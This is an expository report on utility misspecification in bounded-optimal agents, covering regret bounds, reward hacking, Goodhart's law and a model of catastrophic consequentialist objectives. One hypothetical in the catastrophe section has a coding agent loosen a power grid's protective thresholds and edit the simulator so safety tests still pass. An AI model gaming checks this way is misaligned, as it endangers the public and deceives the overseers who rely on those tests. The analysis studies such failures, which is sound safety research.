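# Utility misspecification in bounded-optimal agents and whether it can be detected

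## What is a bounded-optimal agent, and whose utility does it maximise?

A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program its hardware can run. To define "best", a designer picks the environments in which the agent will have to work, assigns a probability to each, and chooses a utility function, which gives every possible course of events a number. The best program is the one with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities. Russell and Subramanian gave the standard formal definition in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They proposed bounded optimality as the goal for AI research in place of perfect rationality, which no real machine can have.

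The designer writes the utility function and can get it wrong. Where the function appears in the definition of bounded optimality partly determines whether the agent then goes wrong in the same way and whether anyone could notice.

### Origins of the idea

Classical decision theory describes an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility, and it ignores the resources needed to work out which action that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reprints an example that Leonard Savage gave in 1967. To comply fully with the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

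Herbert Simon had introduced the term "bounded rationality" ten years earlier, for a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have. In chess, one of his examples, the minimax algorithm finds the best move by following every line of play to its end, but it would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon proposed "satisficing" instead, which means going through the options until one meets a preset aspiration level. The statistician I. J. Good observed in 1952 that applying the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort, and in 1971 he gave the name "type II rationality" to maximising expected utility with that time and effort taken into account.

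Eric Horvitz worked on the same problem in medical software. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013; first published in 1989) splits the value of a computation into the benefit of knowing more about the problem (the patient's disease, the likely effect of a treatment) and the loss from the computing itself, chiefly through delay. When delay does enough harm, a rough heuristic has a higher expected value than a complete analysis. Horvitz took the utilities from people, working with intensive-care and pathology physicians to find out how much they valued speed, accuracy and a clear explanation. According to Russell and Subramanian, he was already using the phrase "bounded optimality" in 1987.

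### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compare four properties a designer might want in an agent. Their running example is an ordinary personal computer that plays tournament chess against human grandmasters and tries to score as many points as possible. The games are timed, and a player who runs out of time loses.

A perfectly rational computer would, at every moment, make the move that maximises its expected points given everything it has perceived so far. Computing a move takes time, so they claim that no possible program plays this way.

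Calculative rationality requires only that the agent eventually return what would have been the right choice when it began to deliberate. Such a program is easy to write for chess, because it only has to search the tree of possible moves to the end, but it may take 10^50 times too long and lose on time. In their view, most AI research had studied this notion, which left engineers to get good performance in practice by trial and error.

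A metalevel-rational agent optimises its choice of what to compute. For each decision, it runs the sequence of computations that leads to the best action. In chess, each computation expands a position in the game tree, and a metalevel-rational player would expand whichever positions lead it to the best move within the time limit. But working out which positions to expand also takes computation, and is often harder than choosing the move.

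Under bounded optimality, the designer optimises the program as a whole and does not require any single move or stretch of deliberation to be optimal. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory holds 2^26 bits, so it can hold at most 2^(2^26) different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of those programs has the best expected result under chess tournament conditions, though it will still lose games. Russell (2017) explained in a talk, *Defining Intelligence*, that he wanted a definition of intelligence that would necessarily have a solution. The 1995 paper states that the best chess program is not yet known, even though one must exist.

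Game theorists had made a similar move from actions to programs. When two unbounded players play the Prisoner's Dilemma for a fixed number of rounds, their only equilibrium strategy is to defect. In 1985, Abraham Neyman proved that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are finite automata (machines with a limited number of internal states) and the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Limiting the players can therefore change which strategies are optimal and improve the outcome for both.

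### The definition step by step

At each time step, the agent receives a percept and produces an action. An *agent function* f maps every sequence of percepts so far to an action. One possible action is the null action, which does nothing. The theory accounts for thinking time by having the agent produce the null action while it deliberates, even as the world changes.

An *environment* E consists of a set of states, a starting state, a transition function that maps the current state and the agent's action to the next state, and a filter that determines how much of the state the agent perceives. An agent function and an environment together determine exactly one history of states. The environments are deterministic only to keep the notation simple.

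The *architecture* M is the fixed machine. It takes a program l, the program's current internal state and the latest percept, runs the program for one time step, and returns a new internal state and an action. Only a finite number of instructions fit into a step. The *program class* L_M is the set of all programs that M can run. Each program on M produces some agent function, written Agent(l, M), and the functions that some program produces are the feasible ones:

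Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M }

Feasibility is much narrower than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output. It is feasible only if a program on this particular machine gives that output at the right time.

The *utility function* U assigns a real number to each complete history of states. The value of a program in one environment is the utility of the history that it brings about:

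V(l, M, E) = U(the history that Agent(l, M) produces in E)

A designer who is unsure which environment the agent will meet uses a set **E** of environments, with a probability p(E) for each, and takes the average:

V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E)

A perfectly rational agent has the agent function f_opt with the highest value among all agent functions, feasible or not. A bounded-optimal agent has the program with the highest value in the program class:

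l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), with l ranging over L_M

The only change is the set over which utility is maximised, but this makes the standard depend on the machine. *Computational Rationality* (Lewis, Howes and Singh, 2014) applies the definition to psychology and states it as a problem with three inputs: a bounded machine, a distribution of environments and a utility function. The solution is a set of programs, since several may be equally good.

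### A mail sorter with a deadline

Chess is too hard to solve, so Russell and Subramanian prove their results for a simpler problem, an automated mail sorter that scans the address on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. Each letter is a separate episode, and the sorter has to act before the next letter arrives or the mail jams. A letter has utility 1 in the correct bin and 0 in a wrong one. The sorter may also send a letter to a reject bin, which has at least as much utility as a mistake.

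The programs are sequences of decision procedures, such as neural networks of different sizes. Each procedure has a runtime, which is the time it needs to recommend an action, and a quality, which is the expected utility of that action if the machine carries it out at the start of the episode. For a network that reads zip codes, quality is the probability of naming the correct bin. The architecture runs the procedures in order and, when time is up, acts on the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

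A small example in the same paper, separate from the mail sorter but built the same way, has three procedures:

| Procedure | Quality | Runtime |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.2 | 2 seconds |
| r2 | 0.5 | 5 seconds |
| r3 | 0.7 | 7 seconds |

Theorem 1 covers a fixed deadline that the designer knows in advance. The bounded-optimal program is then a single procedure, the one with the highest quality among those that finish in time. This is r1 with 4 seconds, r2 with 6 seconds and r3 with 8 seconds. A program earns the quality of the best procedure it has finished by the deadline, so it can never earn more than the best procedure that fits, and running anything else first only uses up time. Given 8 seconds, the sequence r1, r2, r3 finishes r1 and r2 by second 7 but doesn't complete r3, so it earns 0.5, while running r3 alone earns 0.7. The theorem also covers a simple version of the chess clock, since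 r3 gives the best answers of the three but is worthless with 6 seconds to go.

Sequences become useful when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. The sequence r1, r2 has an answer of quality 0.2 ready from second 2 and one of quality 0.5 from second 7, so its value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Russell and Subramanian give this sequence as a bounded-optimal program. Running r2 alone also has a value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the two programs tie, even though only the sequence has an answer, albeit a poor one, if stopped after 3 seconds. The utility function and the deadline distribution therefore do not determine which program the designer ends up with.

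In a simulated sorter with 40 networks to choose from, the best sequence of networks earned about 7% more utility than the best single network at six letters a minute on the same hardware. These agents are very simple, and the paper concedes that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to reach in a larger class of programs. For anything as complicated as a trained neural network that acts in the world, l_opt is an ideal that training may or may not come close to.

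### The designer's utility

Russell and Subramanian place the utility function U outside both the agent and the environment, as a statement of what the designer is trying to achieve. Some agents may represent U explicitly, but the definition does not require it. For example, a mail sorter's whole program could be a single network that turns an image of an address into a bin number. None of the network's weights needs to represent the value of a correctly delivered letter. The designer used that value earlier, to compare networks and choose one.

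A bounded-optimal agent maximises U in the sense that no other program in its class would score higher. It need not calculate U, estimate it or pursue it. Lewis and colleagues make the same point about people. In their framework, U scores behaviour and affects the mechanism behind it only through the choice of program. They also distinguish the computation needed to run the optimal program, which the agent must do, from the computation needed to find it, which the agent need not do. Biological evolution, cultural evolution or individual learning could find the program.

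One of their examples shows how easily the two utilities can be confused. Volunteers in an experiment responded to a tone by voice and to a visual pattern by hand. They earned points for speed, lost points for answering in the wrong order, and were paid in proportion to their total points. The modellers worked out the best strategy for that points scheme under two competing models of how the mind works. To apply the result to the volunteers, they assumed that each volunteer's own utility matched the points scheme exactly. That assumption is reasonable because money was at stake, but showing that a strategy is optimal for the points scheme does not establish it.

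### When the designer writes the wrong utility

Russell and Subramanian take both U and the environment distribution as given. Their proofs assume correct qualities, correct runtimes and a known distribution of deadlines. They later let a learning algorithm estimate the qualities from training episodes, but each episode comes with the utility obtained, so someone must already have the right U. The paper's "universal" programs suit a whole family of utility functions, but only functions that differ in the timing of rewards and agree on the order of actions. The paper leaves open what happens if the designer writes down the wrong function, which Russell had come to treat as the main risk from AI by his 2017 talk.

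The original theory has one utility function, but that case needs two. The *true utility*, U, scores histories as the designer values them. The *specified utility*, Û (read "U-hat"), is the function the designer writes down or trains the agent on. A *misspecification* is a difference between Û and U that changes how some histories rank. Doubling every score is harmless because every program keeps its rank. But suppose the designer of the chess computer wants tournament points and writes a function that counts captured pieces. Games in which the computer captures the queen but loses then rank above games in which it gives up its queen and wins.

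Because V is an average, squaring a set of positive scores rewards gambling even though it keeps the histories in the same order. A program that earns 0.5 for certain is better than one that earns 0 or 0.9 with equal chances, which averages 0.45. After squaring, the averages are 0.25 and 0.405, so the gamble scores higher. This is a borderline case. The designer gets the worse program, but it does not count as a misspecification because no history has changed rank.

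*Regret* measures the damage. Write l_U for the best program under the true utility, l_Û for the best program under the specified one, and V_U for value as the true utility measures it. Then

regret = V_U(l_U) − V_U(l_Û)

where both programs come from the same class L_M and face the same environments. Regret is never negative, and it is zero when the wrong function happens to pick a program that is also best under the right one. If several programs tie under Û, as r2 and the sequence r1, r2 did above, regret can depend on which of them the designer happens to get.

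Holding the program class fixed separates regret from the losses caused by the machine's limits. Suppose that over ten games a perfectly rational player would score 9 points, the best program for points on this computer scores 6, and the best program for captured pieces scores 2. The computer's limits account for 3 of the missing points, and the wrong utility accounts for the other 4. A faster computer can reduce the 3-point loss, but its effect on the 4-point loss is not obvious. A mistaken environment distribution is a separate fault, in which the designer scores histories correctly but averages them with the wrong weights.

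An error is *detectable* if an observer can find it before it does harm. This depends on what the observer has access to, which might be scores under Û, the agent's behaviour, its internals, or a set of cases that someone has judged by the true utility. An observer who sees only the chess computer's piece counts will think the program is excellent. One who sees the results of practice games will soon suspect a fault, but one who sees only the tournament results will suspect it too late. Reading the code may not help, since the program can be the best possible piece-capturer without containing any function that counts pieces.

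## Does the best program for a wrong utility reproduce the error?

An agent can inherit a misspecification from the specified utility in three senses, and it can do so in one sense without the others.

An agent inherits the error by *selection* if the designer used the wrong utility to choose its program. This is true by definition of every agent that is bounded-optimal for Û, however it behaves. An agent inherits the error in its *behaviour* if another program in the class would have earned more true utility, that is, if its regret is above zero. Only some wrong utilities cause this. An agent inherits the error as an *internal goal* if its program represents Û and uses it to pick actions, which bounded optimality does not require.

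The chess designer who counts captured pieces could end up with a program that has the wrong goal, the wrong behaviour, or both. A program that searches ahead for the line of play that wins the most material contains the wrong goal. But its behaviour may carry no error against opponents so weak that they lose every game in which they lose their pieces, because it may score as many points against them as any other program could. A neural network that the designer chose for its captures may contain no piece count and still lose games it could have won against strong opponents. A program may also contain a goal that matches neither U nor Û.

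### A bound on the loss

Suppose U and Û differ by at most ε on every history. The value of a program is a weighted average of the utilities of histories, so V_U(l) and V_Û(l) also differ by at most ε, for every program l. Three lines then limit the regret:

V_U(l_U) ≤ V_Û(l_U) + ε

V_Û(l_U) ≤ V_Û(l_Û)

V_Û(l_Û) ≤ V_U(l_Û) + ε

The outer two lines use the limit on the error. The middle line holds because l_Û is the best program in the class under Û. Together they give

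regret = V_U(l_U) − V_U(l_Û) ≤ 2ε

The only fact the argument uses about the program class is that it contains both programs, so the bound is the same for a slow machine and a fast one. If training finds only a program within η of the best under Û, the middle line weakens by η and the bound becomes 2ε + η.

Russell and Subramanian applied the same argument to errors made by the algorithm that learns the mail sorter's procedures and estimates their qualities. If each procedure is within ε of the best one with the same runtime, and each estimate is within ε_q of the true quality, the resulting program is with high probability within ε + 2ε_q of the bounded-optimal one. The estimation error ε_q comes from having too few training episodes, so it shrinks as more are added. More episodes do not reduce an error in the utility function, because the same wrong function scores every episode.

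The condition "on every history" is hard to meet, because a utility function can be right about nearly everything and badly wrong about one kind of history, such as a chess game in which the computer captures the opponent's queen but loses the game. The bound is then useless because ε is as large as the full range of scores.

### A mail sorter that counts the wrong thing

This example, constructed for this report, compares the bound with the actual loss. The mail sorter has the same three procedures as before, r1, r2 and r3, with runtimes of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The designer's specified utility, Û, counts letters routed to a delivery bin. Out of 100 letters, r1 routes 20 to a delivery bin, r2 routes 50 and r3 routes 70, so their qualities under Û are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. They send the rest to the reject bin.

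The designer really wants letters in the *right* bin. A correctly routed letter is worth 1, a rejected letter 0 and a misrouted letter −1, because someone has to find it and send it on. In the original sorter, a mistake scored 0. Both r1 and r2 route only letters they can read. The slowest procedure, r3, correctly routes the same 50 letters as r2, then guesses wrong on 20 letters with illegible addresses. Its true quality is therefore 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, while r1 and r2 keep their qualities of 0.2 and 0.5.

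With a fixed deadline, the best program is the single best procedure that finishes in time:

| Deadline | Best under Û | Best under U | Regret | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | r1 | r1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 seconds | r2 | r2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 seconds | r3 | r2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The bounds in the table come from errors in the programs' values, which are averages over histories, because the three-line argument requires only these averages to be close. For r3, the average is 0.7 under Û and 0.3 under U, so ε is 0.4 and the bound is 0.8. Using errors on single histories would give a bound of 4, because Û gives a misrouted letter 1 and U gives it −1, an error of 2. With a deadline of 4 or 6 seconds, r3 never finishes, so Û gives every program its correct value and the bound is zero.

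At 8 seconds the actual regret is a quarter of the bound, for two reasons. First, the bound allows Û to underrate the best program by 0.4 and overrate the chosen one by 0.4. Here Û never underrates a program, so the bound falls to 0.4. Second, the bound does not account for the lead of r3 over r2 under Û, which is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Subtracting this lead gives the actual regret, 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

The sorter inherits the error by selection at all three deadlines, since the designer used the letter count each time, but it inherits a behavioural error only at 8 seconds. At 4 and 6 seconds, the same program in the class is best under both utilities, and Û is wrong about letters that the sorter never has time to guess at. The same is true if the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds. The best programs under Û are then worth 0.25, and none of them ever completes r3,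 so the regret is zero.

The three-line argument also shows that if l_Û beats every other program by more than 2ε under Û, it is the best program under U, because an error of at most ε in each program's score cannot close the gap. A designer can calculate the lead from the scores under Û but needs independent information about U to know ε. At 8 seconds the lead is 0.2, and it would have to exceed 0.8 for this argument to rule out a behavioural error.

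The sorter need not inherit the error as an internal goal at any deadline, since its networks only have to name bins.

### Errors that build up over time

Many agents collect utility step by step, so small errors at each step add up. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent that receives between 0 and 1 units of utility at each time step. It discounts the future by a factor γ, so a unit received n steps from now counts for γ^n. Its total discounted utility is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

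If the agent's utility function is off by at most ε at each step, the value of any policy (a rule for choosing actions) is off by at most ε/(1−γ). By the three-line argument, the loss is then at most 2ε/(1−γ). As a share of the maximum total, this is 2ε, whatever the discount factor γ. An error of 0.05 per step can therefore reduce the total by a tenth of the maximum.

Their worst-case example has two actions. Action 1 is truly worth 1 and action 0 is truly worth 1 − 2ε, but the agent's utility function assigns 1 − ε to both. The agent is indifferent, so it may take action 0 forever and lose 2ε at every step, for a discounted total of exactly 2ε/(1−γ). The tie is not essential. If action 0 is truly worth slightly more than 1 − 2ε and the utility function still overrates it by ε, the agent strictly prefers action 0 and loses almost as much.

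Random errors do less damage, though not by much. Suppose a separate coin flip makes each utility ε too high or ε too low, with utilities capped at 1. In the same two-action world, the actions then look equal a quarter of the time. If the agent picks the worse one whenever that happens, it loses ε/2 per step on average, a quarter of the worst case.

The agent in this model has the wrong utility function as its internal goal and maximises it perfectly. The bound also applies to agents without such a goal, because the argument requires only that the policy be the best available under the wrong function.

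Tětek and colleagues mainly study agents that can rewrite themselves. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the policy it will follow at the next step. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by having this option. The 2020 paper compares four departures from perfect rationality and calculates how much value an agent can lose from a later step onwards. Except in the last row, the table applies the paper's formulas to γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, where an agent can earn at most 10.

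| Defect | Meaning of the error | Largest loss | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimisation | total value up to ε below the best | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 | can grow exponentially |
| Wrong utility | up to ε off at each step | 0.2 | does not grow |
| Wrong beliefs | probabilities of the next percept up to ε off | 1.65 | does not grow |
| Too much discounting | γ = 0.9 where 0.95 is right | about 8.5 out of 20 | does not grow |

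Since ε measures something different in each row, the losses are not directly comparable. They also respond differently to a longer horizon. With γ = 0.99, the loss from the wrong utility is at most 2 units out of a possible 100. For wrong beliefs, the bound is 99.5, and the true worst case is at least half of that. Prediction errors compound, and the chance that actual events have diverged from the predicted ones by step t can be as high as 1 − (1−ε)^t, whereas an error in scoring one step does not affect the scoring of the next.

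An agent with a wrong utility function stays at its initial level of error because it judges every possible rewrite of itself by that function. If it optimises perfectly, it never switches to a lower-scoring policy, so the loss stays below 2ε/(1−γ) at every later step.

An imperfect optimiser has no such protection. A loss of δ at step t reduces the value at step 1 by only γ^(t−1)·δ, so an agent within ε of the optimum at step 1 may lose as much as ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. The paper constructs a chain of policies that produces such a loss. Each policy takes the good action and hands over to the next, until a preset step after which every policy takes the bad action. With the numbers in the table, the agent acts well for 66 steps and badly from then on. At step 67 it loses all 10 units it could still have earned, but discounted to step 1 this loss is less than 0.01.

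A bounded-optimal agent is usually an imperfect optimiser in this sense, because its hardware prevents it from performing as well as a perfectly rational agent. Whether it can decay in this way depends on the specified utility. V scores complete histories, so if the designer weights every step of a long run equally, a program that goes bad after 66 steps gets a low score, and any steadier program in the class beats it. If Û discounts heavily, the decay barely lowers the program's score. Tětek and colleagues point out that designers may introduce a discount factor only to make the computation manageable, even though they care about the long run. In that case, the discount factor is itself a misspecification, and the later decay is part of the regret.

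These are worst cases, and the paper warns that not every such agent will perform this badly. The analysis assumes that the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that no human operator can correct it.

### Why the size of the program class matters

Regret compares only two programs, the best one under each utility. Training usually passes through many programs and may stop before it reaches the best one. A designer might therefore want the stronger guarantee that no change to the program raises the specified utility while lowering the true one.

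*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this guarantee for reward functions, which score each step of a history and add up the scores. A pair of reward functions is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*, even if one function ranks two policies equally and the other does not.

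Their example is a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Each clean room is truly worth 1. If the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the pair of true and designed rewards is unhackable. If the designer rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, since cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but has a lower true value. Giving every room a reward of 1 when their true values differ can also be safe or unsafe. It does no harm when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, cleaning it alone is truly better than cleaning the other two rooms, but the designer's reward ranks it lower.

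Whether a pair is hackable does not determine whether it produces regret. In the last case the pair is hackable, but the best policy under either function is to clean the whole house, so the regret is zero. In the first case the pair is unhackable, but a robot with no reward for the kitchen may leave it dirty and lose 1. An unhackable pair can produce regret only when l_Û and l_U tie under Û, as they do here. If l_Û scores strictly higher than l_U under Û, unhackability means that it cannot score lower under U.

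The main result of Skalse and colleagues concerns *stochastic* policies, which may choose actions at random with any probabilities. Over the set of all such policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. This is because the designer can adjust a stochastic policy slightly in any direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same result by looking at how a policy's value under each reward function changes with such adjustments. Unless both values rise in exactly the same direction everywhere, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other, and the policies before and after it form a misordered pair.

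The result still holds if we consider only good policies, meaning those within any fixed distance of the best, however small. It also holds for policies that are almost deterministic. More generally, it holds for any set that contains some policy and all policies sufficiently close to it.

A finite set of policies contains no such region. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward function on a finite set of policies, there is another, non-constant function that ranks the policies differently but is unhackable with respect to the first. Their proof gradually turns the first function into its opposite. Some strict preference must become a tie before it can reverse, and the function at that point has the required properties.

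*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this theorem. Each policy has a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The theorem fails if these lists, treated as points, all lie on a single line. It fails for any set of two policies, because a second reward function can only rank them the same way as the first, reverse the ranking or rank them equally. The correction is minor, since larger sets of policies rarely line up this way.

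The program class of a real computer is finite, so the impossibility result for all stochastic policies does not strictly apply to a bounded-optimal agent. But the theorem for finite policy sets guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the designer may not have written one. The unhackable proxies can also be very close to the original utility. In one small environment with four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 possible orderings. For each of the 12, the designer can give only one pair of policies equal value without making all four equal.

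The cleaning robot shows that the guarantee can fail when the policy class grows only slightly. Suppose the house and the rewards stay the same, but the robot may also decide by a coin flip whether to clean a room. It now has 27 policies instead of 8, still a finite number. Under the proxy, which rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom, cleaning the attic on a coin flip scores 0.5 and cleaning the kitchen for certain scores 0. Their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy that was unhackable for the simpler robot is now hackable.

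A restricted program class therefore protects the designer when it leaves out the programs on which the two utilities disagree. A finite class may still include such programs, because a large computer can run enough programs to nearly fill the space of policies. The theorems assume rewards that depend only on the current state and action, whereas Russell and Subramanian's utility may depend on the whole history. Skalse and colleagues stress that their definition is strict and that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking. They conclude that, in practice, designers have to prevent hacking by limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimisation.

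### When extra speed can make up for not knowing the utility

A constant-factor increase in computing speed is enough to make up for some gaps in the designer's knowledge of the utility. Russell and Subramanian prove this for the case where the designer doesn't know the time-dependence, which is how the utility of an action falls as the agent delays it.

Their result uses a weaker standard than bounded optimality. A program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there is a constant k such that, on a machine k times as fast, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. This must hold in the worst case, for all environments above a certain complexity. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors when they compare the running times of algorithms. A program is *universally* asymptotically bounded-optimal if it meets this standard for every utility function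 in a family whose members differ only in time-dependence and rank the actions in the same order.

The designer builds a universal program by running a sequence of programs, each a good one for a fixed deadline twice as long as the one before. For the three procedures with qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, the deadlines are 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. No procedure finishes within 1 second, r1 is best for 2 and 4 seconds, and r3 is best for 8, so the universal program runs r1 twice and then r3.

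On a machine four times as fast, the universal program has an answer of quality 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, the bounded-optimal sequence r1, r2 for a deadline between 0 and 10 seconds reaches quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7. The universal program is at least as good at every moment, although its designer never used the distribution of deadlines.

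The factor of four comes from the doubling. For any deadline d, the next deadline in the series is less than 2d. Running every program up to and including that one takes less than 4d, because each deadline is longer than all the earlier ones put together. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes them all by time d. In general, Russell and Subramanian's lemma requires a speed-up of at least four times the largest constant any component program needs. In their simulated mail sorter, a universal program with four times the speed had higher throughput and accuracy than the specialised programs, whatever the distribution of arrival times.

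The program still needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, as the arrival of the next letter does, the program acts on the best answer it has. Without a signal, the designer has to supply an aspiration level, which is the quality that the specialised program would have reached by the time it acts. For example, when each second of delay reduces utility by a fixed amount, the right moment to stop depends on that amount, so the program cannot calculate the moment from the qualities alone.

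The guarantee does not cover errors in how the actions are ranked. In the constructed mail sorter, Û ranks r3 above r2, the reverse of their order under U. A universal program built from the qualities under Û leaves out r2. On the faster machine it finishes r3 after 2.75 seconds and from then on acts on r3's guesses, which have a true quality of 0.3. Increasing the speed further will not raise this to the 0.5 that r2 would have achieved.

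## Do computational limits shrink the inherited error or make it worse?

A computational limit shrinks the error when it rules out behaviour that the specified utility overrates, as a 6-second deadline did for the mail sorter. It makes the error worse when it rules out behaviour that would have been best under both utilities. Much of the theory is about another kind of limit, which leaves every behaviour available but weakens the specified utility's influence on the choice.

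### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams. Students who understand a subject usually score higher, but students under enough pressure to score well may cheat, which raises their marks without improving their understanding.

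*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the specified utility Û, rather than some default, drives an agent's choice of behaviour. The law predicts that as this pressure rises from zero, the true utility U first improves along with Û, then peaks and falls.

To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues trained agents in small simulated worlds (grids, cliffs, random networks of states and branching trees). They made proxies by mixing a randomly drawn true reward function with a second random one in varying proportions. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then dropped as the agent was optimized harder for the proxy. The drop was less severe for short-sighted agents, which discount the future heavily. The percentage comes from random rewards in tiny worlds, so it is not an estimate of how often a real designer's utility function will fail in this way.

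### A model in which competence is the danger

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that for a sufficiently capable agent, this curve ends in catastrophe. In the paper's model, each policy determines the probability of each outcome, and an outcome can be a whole history of the world. The true utility gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer supplies Û in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected Û. Both functions score only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about, so the paper calls them consequentialist.

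Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two kinds of ignorance. An *uninformed policy* contains no information about the environment or about U. If a randomly initialised neural network controls a humanoid robot, the robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. V₀ is the highest expected true utility that any uninformed policy can achieve. An *uninformed utility function* is more dangerous. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random function of its camera images would rearrange the world to suit that function, possibly into a state nobody would want. V̄ is the highest expected true utility from maximising an uninformed utility function, and they assume it is close to zero and far below V₀. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between V̄ and V₀.

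The gap exists because almost every random network leaves the robot on the floor, while an arbitrary goal can specify any physically possible outcome. Another example is a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software, with a utility function based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A less competent agent could not get its changes accepted.

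### How many bits a safe utility function needs

Theorem 1 gives the minimum amount of information about U that the designer must build into Û to keep the agent above the threshold. The measure is the mutual information I(U; Û), in bits. A designer who sends the agent a message of fixed length describing U needs at least that many bits. Write σ̄ for the standard deviation of the true utility that results from maximising the best uninformed utility function. Then

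I(U; Û) ≥ (1/p_att) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The second factor is a *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical. For two biased coins that land heads with probabilities a and b, it is

D(a ‖ b) = a·log(a/b) + (1−a)·log((1−a)/(1−b))

With a threshold of 0.5, the divergence is 2.3 bits when V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and 4.0 bits when that sum is 0.001. The divergence grows roughly with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome.

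The first factor is attainability. Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent trying to produce it would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p_att is the largest of these probabilities. If p_att is small, one safe outcome is not enough, because the agent probably won't be able to reach it. The designer needs a contingency plan with about 1/p_att alternatives.

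A simple case from the paper shows why the factors multiply. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe, and outcomes fall at random into 1,000 groups. The environment makes only one group attainable, and the designer does not know which. The agent brings about whichever attainable outcome Û ranks highest, so it is safe half the time only if Û ranks a safe outcome first in about half of the groups. This takes at least 2.3 bits per group on average, or 2,300 bits in total.

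For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome, a full record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. They conclude that the total is prohibitive. But the divergence factor counts the bits needed to find *some* safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one completely. If one outcome in 100 is safe and the plan needs a billion entries, the bound is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which a designer can supply. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or any given outcome is extraordinarily hard to reach, and the paper gives illustrative values for these quantities, not measurements.

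The theorem also assumes that the true utilities of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Human values are plainly not independent, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike a similar one. Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes into cells, so that all outcomes in a cell have the same value and different cells are independent. The bound keeps its form, but p_att now refers to reaching any outcome in a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

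That argument is weaker for broad cells. If all the futures in which the grid stays up and its safety thresholds stay in place were equally good, a capable agent could almost always reach one of them. The attainability factor would then be close to 1, and the bound would shrink to a few bits. The disagreement is about how finely human values divide up the future. The paper leaves a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

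The result also assumes that what the designer values is unrelated to which outcomes the environment makes attainable, and it needs a benign default. A robot lying on the floor harms nobody, but random commands to a power grid that the agent already controls could cause a blackout. In that case V₀ would be close to V̄, leaving little room for a threshold between them.

### Goldilocks' law

Marklund and colleagues also consider an agent under limited optimisation pressure. It chooses its policy at random from a distribution P, which balances the specified utility against closeness to a default distribution P₀. In their theorem, P₀ gives equal probability to all the best uninformed policies. The agent's distribution maximises

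λ·V_Û(P) − D(P ‖ P₀)

where V_Û(P) is the expected specified utility and λ is the optimisation pressure. The solution multiplies the default probability of each policy by exp(λ·V_Û), using that policy's own value, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At λ = 0 the agent follows the default, and as λ grows it approaches full maximisation of Û.

Theorem 3, which the paper calls Goldilocks' law, shows that however few bits K a designer can convey about U, there is some Û carrying at most K bits, and some pressure λ above zero, for which the agent does better than V₀. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how good they really are.

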